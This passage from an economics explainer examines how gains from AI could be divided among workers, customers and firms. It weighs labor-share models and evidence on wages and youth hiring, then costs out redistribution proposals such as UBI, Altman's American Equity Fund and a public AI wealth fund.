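where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what one unit of it produces. A worker adds to output only by freeing the computers that would otherwise do her job, so her pay settles at what that computing power could produce. If she does work that nobody has bothered to automate, she earns less than that, because otherwise a firm would automate it.

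Suppose it takes computing worth $60,000 a year to replace each of the town's 100 workers, and the town's computers produce $4 million a year. Workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million in total, so the labor share is 60 percent. If the town gets ten times as much computing power, the computers produce $40 million, workers still earn $6 million, and the labor share falls to 13 percent. With a hundred times as much computing power and the same pay, it falls to 1.5 percent.

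By Restrepo's own figures, this could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers in 2023 at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of those machines. Even if the machines' total doubled every year, they would need 16 to 23 years to catch up. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so these numbers are a very loose guide to the labor share.

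Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with less than they earned before AGI. Suppose 1 percent of them moved to a town without AI and worked as people do now. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, so in an efficient economy they would already have moved.

He acknowledges that the argument can fail if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the AI economy could outbid the town without AI for it. The argument also applies only to the total. If software learns to do jobs one after another and there is plenty of computing power to run it, workers in each job suddenly lose their pay premium. Those whose work is still hard to automate may temporarily earn more than ever.

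Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are much more pessimistic about pay. They describe a race between automation, which takes tasks from workers, and investment, which makes the remaining workers more valuable. If the amount of capital stays the same, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then fall. If there is a limit to how complex human work is, machines eventually do all of it and wages collapse, but wages may rise forever if some work is always too complex for machines.

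The two models seem to disagree mostly because they treat existing tools differently. In Restrepo's model, workers have no machines before AGI, so they give up nothing if they move to a town without AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers already earn high wages because they use a lot of capital. To keep working in the old way, they would have to rent equipment at the prices an AI economy would pay for it. Korinek and Suh also assume that a unit of capital does as much as a worker on any automated task, so when machines can do everything, a worker earns only what one unit of capital earns. How far wages would fall in practice depends on what it costs to replace a person.

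In one simulation, AI automates many jobs quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. So neither a fall in wages nor a long rise would prove that the trend was permanent.

### If nearly all income goes to owners

If capital earns nearly all income, people's incomes depend on how much of it they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless something breaks it up. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital was of little use without extra workers. As the rich bought more of it, each machine earned less and wages rose. Robots that work on their own would remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

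Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. If all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

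Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing even from there, because the rich save more and can get better returns. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10 percent a year and saves four-fifths of that. Another has $100,000, earns 6 percent and saves a fifth. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second, and after 30 years it is about 700 times as rich. The rich can also buy into private companies, which held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and that it would have to be global, since robot factories could move to wherever taxes were low.

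Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent. He objects to the claim that it would reach 100 percent, which would require either machines that could perfectly replace people at every task, or capital that could grow forever without its return falling too low to justify more investment.

He adds that fast progress raises the return investors need. If a machine loses 30 percent of its value each year because better ones appear, and savers want 3 percent for waiting, it must earn 33 percent of its cost every year. A robot that earns half its cost in a year is worth buying. One that takes five years to pay for itself earns only 20 percent, so investors stop adding robots while workers still receive a share of income. This objection is weaker than it looks, though. An old chip usually loses value because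 the same money now buys a better one, and the old chip can keep working. Investors need compensation for that loss, but society's computing power can still grow quickly.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 5 percent after tax, and the government takes half the return. Machines must then earn 10 percent before tax, so firms install fewer of them, workers produce less and their pay falls. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers could spend their money instead of investing it.

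The objection holds as long as workers depend on machines. In Restrepo's end state they no longer do, because pay depends on how much a unit of computing power can produce, not on how many units there are. A tax that slowed the building of computers would then leave wages about where they were. Trammell and Patel could therefore be right about the tax in the end, while Albrecht is right about the decades before, which are the ones today's workers will live through.

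### Whether demand for people could stop the fall

In the research organization Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell revisits his and Patel's assumption that machines could replace people entirely. However good robots get, they can't supply a concert by human musicians. If people tire of everything machines make so quickly that the value of one more unit falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, human work would be scarce and increasingly expensive, like the land in Song's model, and the labor share could even rise toward 100 percent. This wouldn't require a strong preference for people, only a limit to how much anyone wants of everything else.

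Trammell still thinks the share will probably fall, for two reasons. First, people's time is limited. A live performance takes up an evening, and if machines offered a far better evening, many people would skip the performance even if it were free. Second, as with his Mongolian singers, people keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other firms kept inventing new sodas.

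He also cites Hubmer's 2023 study of the US economy, which found that richer people spend a larger part of their budget on goods that take a lot of labor. That should have raised labor's share of income as the country got richer, but that share fell because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation now come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP, so Imas's relational sector would have to grow mostly in work like nursing and teaching.

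A high labor share wouldn't guarantee broad abundance either. A few star performers could earn most of the wages, leaving nearly everyone else no better off than if the money had gone to shareholders.

### A smaller share or a smaller paycheck

Trammell distinguishes wages from labor's share of income, using Italy as an example. Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were the only people in it, because they can trade with everyone else. Similarly, people could earn a tiny share of a vast robot economy and still be better paid than they are now. He isn't certain of this, and thinks wages could even fall to zero if nobody wanted to spend time on what people offer.

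If wages collapse, most people will need payments to live. If wages hold and only labor's share of income falls, people can support themselves, but the new wealth goes to someone else. A median worker whose pay stayed at $64,064 would have exactly what the test promise offers, in an economy that might be ten or a hundred times as rich. That would hardly make "everyone wealthy", as Musk put it. Pay would have to rise far above today's level to do that, and in Restrepo's model it can't rise above the cost of the computers that could do the work.

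Most people would therefore need some of the capital income, and the labor share is a poor guide to whether they get it. A chief executive's salary is part of the labor share, but the dividends paid to a retired teacher's pension fund are capital income. If every household owned an equal part of the robots, a country could have a labor share of 5 percent and very little poverty.

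## See who has received the gains so far

Suppose the AI that replaces the town's bookkeepers costs only 6 cents a meal to run. The bookkeepers cost 72 cents a meal, so the switch frees up 66 cents. The AI company charges the kitchens 46 cents and keeps 40 after running costs. The remaining 26 cents can go to the cooks as higher pay, to diners as cheaper meals, or to the kitchen owners as profit. Real gains from AI are split among the same four groups: workers, customers, firms that use AI and firms that sell it. Economists know most about the workers, because governments and payroll companies record wages every month.

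### Workers who use AI

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including software development and marketing. They matched the answers to government records of the workers' earnings and hours.

A method called difference-in-differences can estimate AI's effect on pay. Suppose chatbot users' pay rose from $50,000 to $54,000 after ChatGPT's launch, while pay for similar people in the same occupation who don't use chatbots rose from $48,000 to $52,000. Both groups gained $4,000, so the estimated effect of AI is zero, even though the users earn more. The comparison mostly removes the effects of interest rates and the state of the economy, because both groups experienced the same conditions.

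Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effect on pay in Denmark was close to zero two years after the launch, and they can rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. RFBerlin's summary of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, adds that the same holds for daily users and for people who save more than an hour per day of use. About 98 percent of users said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

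The 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* estimated that the average time saved was about 3 percent of working hours and that 3 to 7 percent of the gain reached workers as pay. For a worker earning the US median of $64,064, 3 percent of the year's work is worth $1,922. If 5 percent of that reached her pay, she would get $96.

The pay records are consistent with a raise of up to 2 percent, which would be two-thirds of the value of the time saved. The case that workers received very little of that value therefore depends largely on what they say about their own pay.

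Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, so their employers got more work for the same wages. Not all of that work adds to output. About 35 percent of the tasks that chatbots created involve reviewing AI output or checking compliance, such as teachers checking whether students used a chatbot to write their homework.

Chatbot users who switched occupations, often into IT support or clerical work, had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers. They are too few to change the average, and people who change jobs often get a raise anyway.

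The method compares the pay of AI users and non-users, so it would not detect a loss that affected both equally. This could happen if AI made every marketing worker less valuable. Humlum and Vestergaard posted their latest version in March 2026, but its records stop in December 2024, so they cover chatbots and almost none of the AI agents that came later.

### Young people trying to get hired

A firm can stop hiring without changing its employees' pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked for this in records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. Fortune (2026) reports that their online dashboard uses data on 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations.

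Researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the other group's 110. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has held up.

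Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Their employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced people has grown in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

Interest rates are an obvious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and software companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in several ways:

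- They left out technology firms and computer occupations.
- They adjusted for how exposed each job was to rising interest rates and to remote work.
- They looked at the timing, and found that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The gap remained after all of these checks, but it shrank when the researchers accounted for education, and part of it emerged before AI use was widespread. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

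Adjusting for remote work is hard because it overlaps so much with exposure to AI that researchers can't separate their effects well. Software developers, for example, rank near the top for both, and janitors rank near the bottom for both.

A relative gap can also exaggerate the number of lost jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 move from the exposed group to the other. The exposed group now employs 950 and the other 1,050, a gap of 9.5 percent, but nobody is out of work.

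### France and Canada

French data show a similar drop in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or help with the work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring at 28 percent in office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts it at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

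But Bergeaud and colleagues also find that fewer contracts are ending. A firm with 100 employees that loses 12 a year has to hire 12 to stay the same size. If only 8 leave, it hires 8, so hiring falls by a third even though the firm has cut no jobs. Young people looking for work are worse off either way, but the cause may be that people are staying in their jobs.

They also compared firms that use AI heavily with other French firms, which face the same interest rates and economy. Total employment did not differ significantly between the two groups. That is reassuring, though firms that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster, which could hide some job losses.

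Canadian data give even less reason to think AI is the main cause of young workers' slower job growth. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, sorts jobs by how exposed they are to AI and by how far AI is likely to help workers rather than replace them. From November 2022 to December 2025, the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5 percent, half as fast as the number aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, growth did not differ significantly between exposed and less exposed jobs. If AI were the main cause, young people should have fallen behind mostly in the exposed jobs.

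Mehdi and Frenette list other possible causes, including the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, trade tensions with the United States, and a surge of immigrants and international students looking for work. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study reached much the same conclusion.

Two Canadian findings fit the American pattern better. The number of coders under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs.

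The broad Canadian categories may also hide an effect. The group of jobs that AI is most likely to replace includes both software engineers and shop assistants, so a fall in one occupation could go unnoticed. There may also have been little effect to find, since only 12 percent of Canadian businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25.

In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. It also reports that young people are finding it harder to get work in AI-related fields while employment of older workers is rising. Together, the studies give good reason to believe that starting a career in an AI-exposed occupation has become harder, but they don't establish how much of that AI caused.

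### The labor share

Workers' share of output is falling, as it would if owners were taking most of the gains from AI, but most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labor share at about 53 percent in US nonfarm businesses. It was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, fell quickly after 2000, and was in the mid-50s when ChatGPT appeared. Economists have blamed earlier automation, imports, and the growth of very large firms that employ few people for each dollar of sales. AI can account for at most the last few points of the decline.

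Even one percentage point of the labor share is worth about $240 billion a year, since nonfarm businesses produce roughly three-quarters of GDP, or about $24 trillion. That is nearly $2,000 for each of the 122.2 million full-time workers.

As with the town's kitchens, pay can rise while the labor share falls. A new industry that needs few people is enough to cause this. If a country pays $53 in wages for $100 of output, and a chip company then adds $4 of output and $1 of pay, total pay rises to $54 while the labor share drops from 53 to 52 percent.

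Official estimates of the labor share also undergo large revisions, and its level depends on the definition, particularly on how statisticians treat the self-employed. The economic model of 2030, for example, started from a labor share of 60 percent. Anyone tracking the labor share should use a single series and look at changes over several years.

### Customers

Customers have gained from cheaper AI. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and a million of them fill several long novels.

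That comparison holds quality fixed at the level of a 2022 model. People who want the best model available pay far more, and agents use many more tokens per job, so a firm's AI bill can rise even as the price per token falls sharply.

Many people use generative AI for free. To find out what it is worth to them, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98.

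1. $98 × 12 months = $1,176 a year for each user.
2. $1,176 × 82 million users = about $96 billion a year.
3. $96 billion ÷ $32 trillion = 0.3 percent of GDP.

Collis and Brynjolfsson put the total at $97 billion for 2024. That is far more than the big AI companies were earning from generative AI at the time, so users probably kept most of the value. The total is likely higher now that many more people use AI.

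The estimate has weaknesses. People tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Asking about a single person also misses what happens when everyone has the same tool. A job applicant might value a chatbot that polishes her cover letter, but if the other applicants have one too, she is no more likely to get the job.

Customers could also gain if firms that use AI charged less for what they sell, but so far there is little sign that firms intend to. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Of the firms using generative AI, 31 percent had already seen productivity gains, and firms in general expected larger gains over the next three years. Yet firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. Competition may force them to cut prices anyway, as it did the robot kitchens, but a firm that has not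 planned for lower prices presumably expects to keep the savings or spend them on something else.

### Firms that use AI

There is less evidence on the profits of firms that use AI than on their sales and employment. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), Aghion, Bunel and colleagues found that French firms sold more and employed more people after adopting AI. The effect on jobs depended on how firms used AI. For example, employment grew at firms that used it for computer security and shrank at firms that used it for administration.

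Marciniak cites a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues of US firms that invested heavily in AI, mostly before ChatGPT existed. These firms grew faster than others in sales, staff and stock market value. But the gains went mainly to firms that were already large, and their industries became more concentrated. Some of a large firm's gains can come from smaller rivals, such as a shopkeeper who loses customers to a bigger competitor with better software.

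Sales growth doesn't show that a firm is more profitable. If all the kitchens in the town buy the same AI, competition may pass the whole saving on to diners or to the AI company. Most executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no change in sales per employee, so many firms may not have much extra profit yet.

The programming industry looks more promising for owners. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for the French statistics office, note that the industry's value added is rising in both the US and France, while its employment has fallen over the past two years, mostly among young entrants. Value added is what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid its suppliers, and it covers wages and profits. Whether the remaining programmers or the shareholders get the increase depends on how hard the programmers are to replace.

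### Firms that sell AI

Nvidia is the clearest winner so far. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue after costs and taxes. About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centers.

At that rate, Nvidia would make $261 billion in profit in a year, or about $970 for every US adult. That would cover only 1.5 percent of the test promise.

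Nvidia's profit shows who has received money, not how much AI has added to the economy. Its customers buy chips expecting to earn the money back later. If they don't, the profit will have been a transfer from their shareholders to Nvidia's.

Marciniak compares the AI boom with the telephone and internet network boom of the late 1990s. US telecommunications companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but people kept using the cables. Investors lost a great deal of money on a technology that benefited almost everyone else. Marciniak adds that AI chips lose value much faster than cables, and that today's investors are mostly profitable companies with plenty of cash, unlike the indebted telephone firms.

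Competition will affect how much of the gains the sellers keep. Marciniak argues that a company that owns data centers, models and popular software can reserve scarce chips for itself and steer its customers toward its own AI. But falling running costs and models that anyone can download give customers alternatives.

### How a $1 trillion rise in share values divides

Profits reach people mainly through shares, and ProMarket reports that US share prices have risen by more than 70 percent since late 2022. At that rate, $10,000 in shares would have grown to about $17,000. But many Americans own no shares, and most of those with shares have only a small amount.

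According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 10 percent of households hold about 87 percent of the stocks and mutual funds that households own, and the richest 1 percent hold about half. The poorer half of households hold about 1 percent. The table shows how a $1 trillion rise in share values would be divided among roughly 134 million households in these proportions.

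| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks | Gain | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $500 billion | $373,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $370 billion | $31,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $120 billion | $2,200 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $10 billion | $150 |

If share values rose by $1 trillion, the richest tenth of households would gain about $65,000 each on average, slightly more than one check under the test promise. If every household owned an equal number of shares, the same rise would give each household about $7,500. For households in the poorer half to gain as much as one check each, share values would have to rise by about $430 trillion, more than 13 times the country's GDP.

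A rise in share values isn't yearly income, but selling 4 percent of the gain each year would bring in about $14,900 for an owner in the top group and $6 for one in the bottom group.

The table makes ownership look somewhat more unequal than it is, because the Federal Reserve counts shares in workplace retirement plans separately, and those are more evenly spread. The table also assigns the whole trillion to US households, although foreign investors own a good part of American companies. Correcting either problem would not change the result much for the poorer half.

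### What layoffs and averages can hide

Company announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that employers sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs they make for other reasons. A company that hired too many people sounds better managed if it blames new technology for the cuts. A commentary in The Globe and Mail notes that Amazon described its cuts as a reversal of excessive hiring during the pandemic, and cites a study that attributed fewer than 5 percent of one year's US layoffs to AI.

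Counting layoffs can also understate the damage. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, as the ADP data suggest, a graduate who never gets an offer doesn't appear in any layoff figure.

National totals are even less sensitive. Suppose young people hold 3 million exposed jobs in a workforce of 160 million, and 19 percent of those jobs disappear. That is 570,000 jobs, a serious loss for people starting out, but only 0.36 percent of the workforce. Ordinary hiring elsewhere could make up for it within a year, and the unemployment rate might not change if some graduates stayed at university.

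An average effect of zero can hide losses too. If a tenth of workers earn 10 percent more because of AI and another tenth earn 10 percent less, average pay doesn't change. The Danish study partly addresses this problem by looking separately at each occupation and at heavy users.

Payroll data leaves out some of the people who lose, such as freelancers. Marciniak cites a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou of freelancers in work that AI can imitate, such as writing and illustration. It found that these freelancers got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the most successful may have lost the most. Their clients could now get text and pictures for almost nothing.

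## Test how the money would reach people

Most households own few shares, and the freelancers and young applicants who seem to have lost work so far have no special claim on the gains from AI. If that continues, broad abundance would require some way to move money from the people who own the machines to everyone else. The main proposals are easiest to compare by asking who pays, what the recipients would own, who could stop the payments, and whether any law provides for them.

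| Proposal | Who pays | What recipients own | Who could stop it | In US law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Taxpayers | Only the cash | Congress | No |
| UHI | Musk names only the Treasury | Only the cash | Congress | No |
| Tax on company shares and land | Shareholders and landowners | Shares and cash | Congress, within constitutional limits | No |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies or taxpayers | A claim on the fund's returns | Congress, or a fall in share prices | Not federally, but Alaska has one |
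| Allotments of computing power | AI companies | A slice of computing power | The companies that run the chips | No |
| Capital accounts | Government, perhaps with gifts of AI shares | An investment account | Nobody easily, after the deposit | Yes, for newborns |
| Wage insurance and retraining | Government | Only the cash or the training | Congress | Retraining, yes. Wage insurance, not for workers in general |

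A UBI is the simplest of these. Paying every adult $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for someone living alone, would cost $4.3 trillion, or 13 percent of GDP. That is a quarter of the cost of the test promise, but it would take most of the $5 trillion or so that the federal government collects each year. The net cost could be far lower. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* cites a 2025 estimate by Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer that a basic income there would cost C$107 billion a year before offsets and at most C$5 billion after them. With offsets that large, much of the money would replace benefits people already get or come back as tax, so their incomes would rise by less than the gross cost suggests.

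No country has permanently adopted a universal basic income (UBI), according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). The test promise represents universal high income (UHI), a larger version of UBI.

On a podcast, Altman suggested giving everybody a slice of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with computing power. People could sell their slice to pay rent, but then their income would depend on the price of computing power. Altman also wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", and if he succeeds, the slice will sell for almost nothing.

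Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse one. Suppose it pays half the difference, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. A manager who earned $86,892 and now earns $42,172 in a service job has lost $44,720 a year, so she gets the maximum of $10,000 a year. That helps, but it ends after two years, and she gets it only if she finds a job.

### The American Equity Fund

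"Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021) proposes a specific way to share the wealth from AI. The title refers to the long-running pattern in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years, and the essay describes a future in which housing, food and education get cheaper in the same way. Each year, large companies would put 2.5 percent of their market value, in new shares, into an American Equity Fund, and landowners would pay in 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal part. Altman offered the plan as "a conversation starter".

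The sum behind it is short.

1. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion. Both double within a decade, to $160 trillion.
2. The tax makes them less attractive to own, so their value falls by 15 percent, to $136 trillion.
3. A 2.5 percent tax raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each. Altman says about $13,500.

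Updating it requires two rough assumptions. US listed companies were worth about $40 trillion in late 2022, and share prices have risen by more than 70 percent since, so they are now worth about $70 trillion. Land is harder to value. If its value has grown as fast as GDP in current dollars since early 2021 (about 40 percent), it is now worth $42 trillion.

| | Altman's forecast for 2031 | With today's values | If today's values double by 2036 |
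|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $100 trillion | $70 trillion | $140 trillion |
| Land | $60 trillion | $42 trillion | $84 trillion |
| Total after a 15% fall | $136 trillion | $95 trillion | $190 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $3.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| Adults | 250 million | 269 million | 269 million |
| Payment per adult | $13,600 | $8,800 | $17,700 |
| Share of $64,064 | 21% | 14% | 28% |

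The figures in the last column are too high, because a dollar will probably buy less in 2036. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $17,700 would be worth about $13,200 at today's prices, or a fifth of the test promise. Altman expected the payment to buy more over time as technology made things cheaper, but consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since he wrote.

A higher tax rate could not close the gap. Paying the whole test promise from today's asset values would take a tax of 18 percent a year, and Altman says the rate has to stay well below the rate at which companies grow, which is 7 percent a year if their value doubles in ten years. For a 2.5 percent tax to pay the whole promise, the assets would have to be worth about seven times as much as now.

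Most of the payment would also not be cash. At today's values, about $5,500 of the $8,800 would arrive as shares. People who need the money for rent would have to sell them, mostly to people with money to spare, so ownership could again become concentrated among the rich. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments, but he says nothing against selling shares they already have. Growiec and colleagues argue that shares handed out equally should not be transferable at all, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. But a share that nobody can sell provides only its dividend, and many AI companies pay little or no dividend.

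Altman foresaw that companies might avoid the tax by moving abroad, staying private, or returning cash to shareholders instead of investing it. He proposed taxing any company that earns enough of its revenue in America, wherever it is based, and letting large private companies' tax bills build up until they go public. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that voters could not keep giving themselves more money. The full rate would apply only after GDP had grown by 50 percent, which by his count took 13 years the last time. At that pace, a law passed now would reach the full rate around 2040.

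### From a check to a stake

In an interview with The Atlantic's chief executive on April 30, 2026, Altman said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" instead. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because the 2021 fund already paid people partly in shares.

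Giving people shares in companies makes economic sense because a fixed check falls behind as the economy grows, while shares would grow with the companies.

OpenAI had proposed the idea in a policy paper that same month. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give all citizens, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves the most important question, where the money comes from, to policymakers and AI companies. According to Weeks, it also supports higher capital gains taxes and taxes on automated labor. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory"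 and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them.

OpenAI has since reportedly proposed donating 1 to 5 percent of itself to the US government to start the fund, so that taxpayers would not have to pay (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). OpenAI was valued at $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, or $158 per adult. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value every year, each adult would get about $6 a year.

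Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times that share, from many more companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would put a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, including new ones when they reach that size (Roll Call, 2026; *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*). His office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 4 percent of that a year would give each adult about $1,040, less than 2 percent of the test promise, and the bill would spend part of the money on education, health care and housing instead.

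So even owning half of the largest AI companies, at present prices, would not replace many paychecks. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, Prospect points out. If AI eliminated a tenth of that, replacing it would take about $1.2 trillion a year, more than four times what the Sanders fund could pay. But the fund's value could grow a great deal if AI did eliminate that many jobs. That is the best argument for a fund over a fixed payment, because the fund would pay most when people most needed the money.

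None of these plans is law. Sanders introduced his bill on June 18, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Senator Mark Kelly has a separate plan for a fund that AI companies would help pay for, according to his office. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the companies might be "giving back something to the public", but Stan found no legal mechanism for doing it.

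The U.S. government already buys stakes in companies without a mechanism for sharing the proceeds with the public. Schena (2026) reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that it has made 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, says the income returns to the government with no specified use, and he sees no rule that would direct it to people harmed by AI. A public stake in OpenAI bought this way would bring money to the Treasury without distributing any of it to the public.

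Ownership also makes the public depend on a few firms. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes the conflict of interest when a government owns part of a company that it regulates. Suppose the $7 trillion fund existed and a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a fifth. The annual payment would fall from $1,040 to $830, and the government would have to explain the $210 loss to every voter. A fund that owned a small share of every large company, as Norway's does, would have much less reason to protect AI firms in particular.

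### Support that rises with unemployment

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed starting with better data on job losses, then adding incentives that keep people in work, such as wage insurance, training grants and tax breaks for firms that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he expects a large part of the labor force to need long-term income support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets) could then fund a UBI. He gives no tax rates or payment size, so his proposal can't yet be compared with the test promise.

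The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay links each response to the unemployment rate.

- At about 5 percent, the government would expand capital accounts, partly with shares in AI companies, and fund wage insurance and retraining.
- At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had used theirs up or could not find a first job.
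- Above the highest unemployment on record, it would look for new taxes and might consider a UBI or a public wealth fund. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for this case.

The unemployment rate may be a poor trigger, judging by Anthropic's own research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive workers lose nearly a third of their income by 2030, and replacing that income would take about 9 percent of GDP. But overall unemployment in that scenario is 11.9 percent, lower than in April 2020 (almost 15 percent) or the Great Depression (about 25 percent), so the third stage would not begin. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of income, but it doesn't say what level of either should count as a trigger.

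The evidence it reviews on the early measures is uneven. In the US, wage insurance appears to have raised employment enough to pay for itself, but Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record. Shorter programs that employers help run have produced significant income gains, presumably because they train people for jobs that are waiting for them. They would work less well if AI were eliminating those jobs.

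In January, Amodei had also suggested that companies in a very rich world might be able to keep paying people in the long term (Fortune, 2026). A company would have to choose to do that, and one that did would have higher costs than competitors that didn't. Anthropic makes a similar point about layoffs, saying that if one firm slows them alone, it loses its market to the others.

### Taxes that keep working

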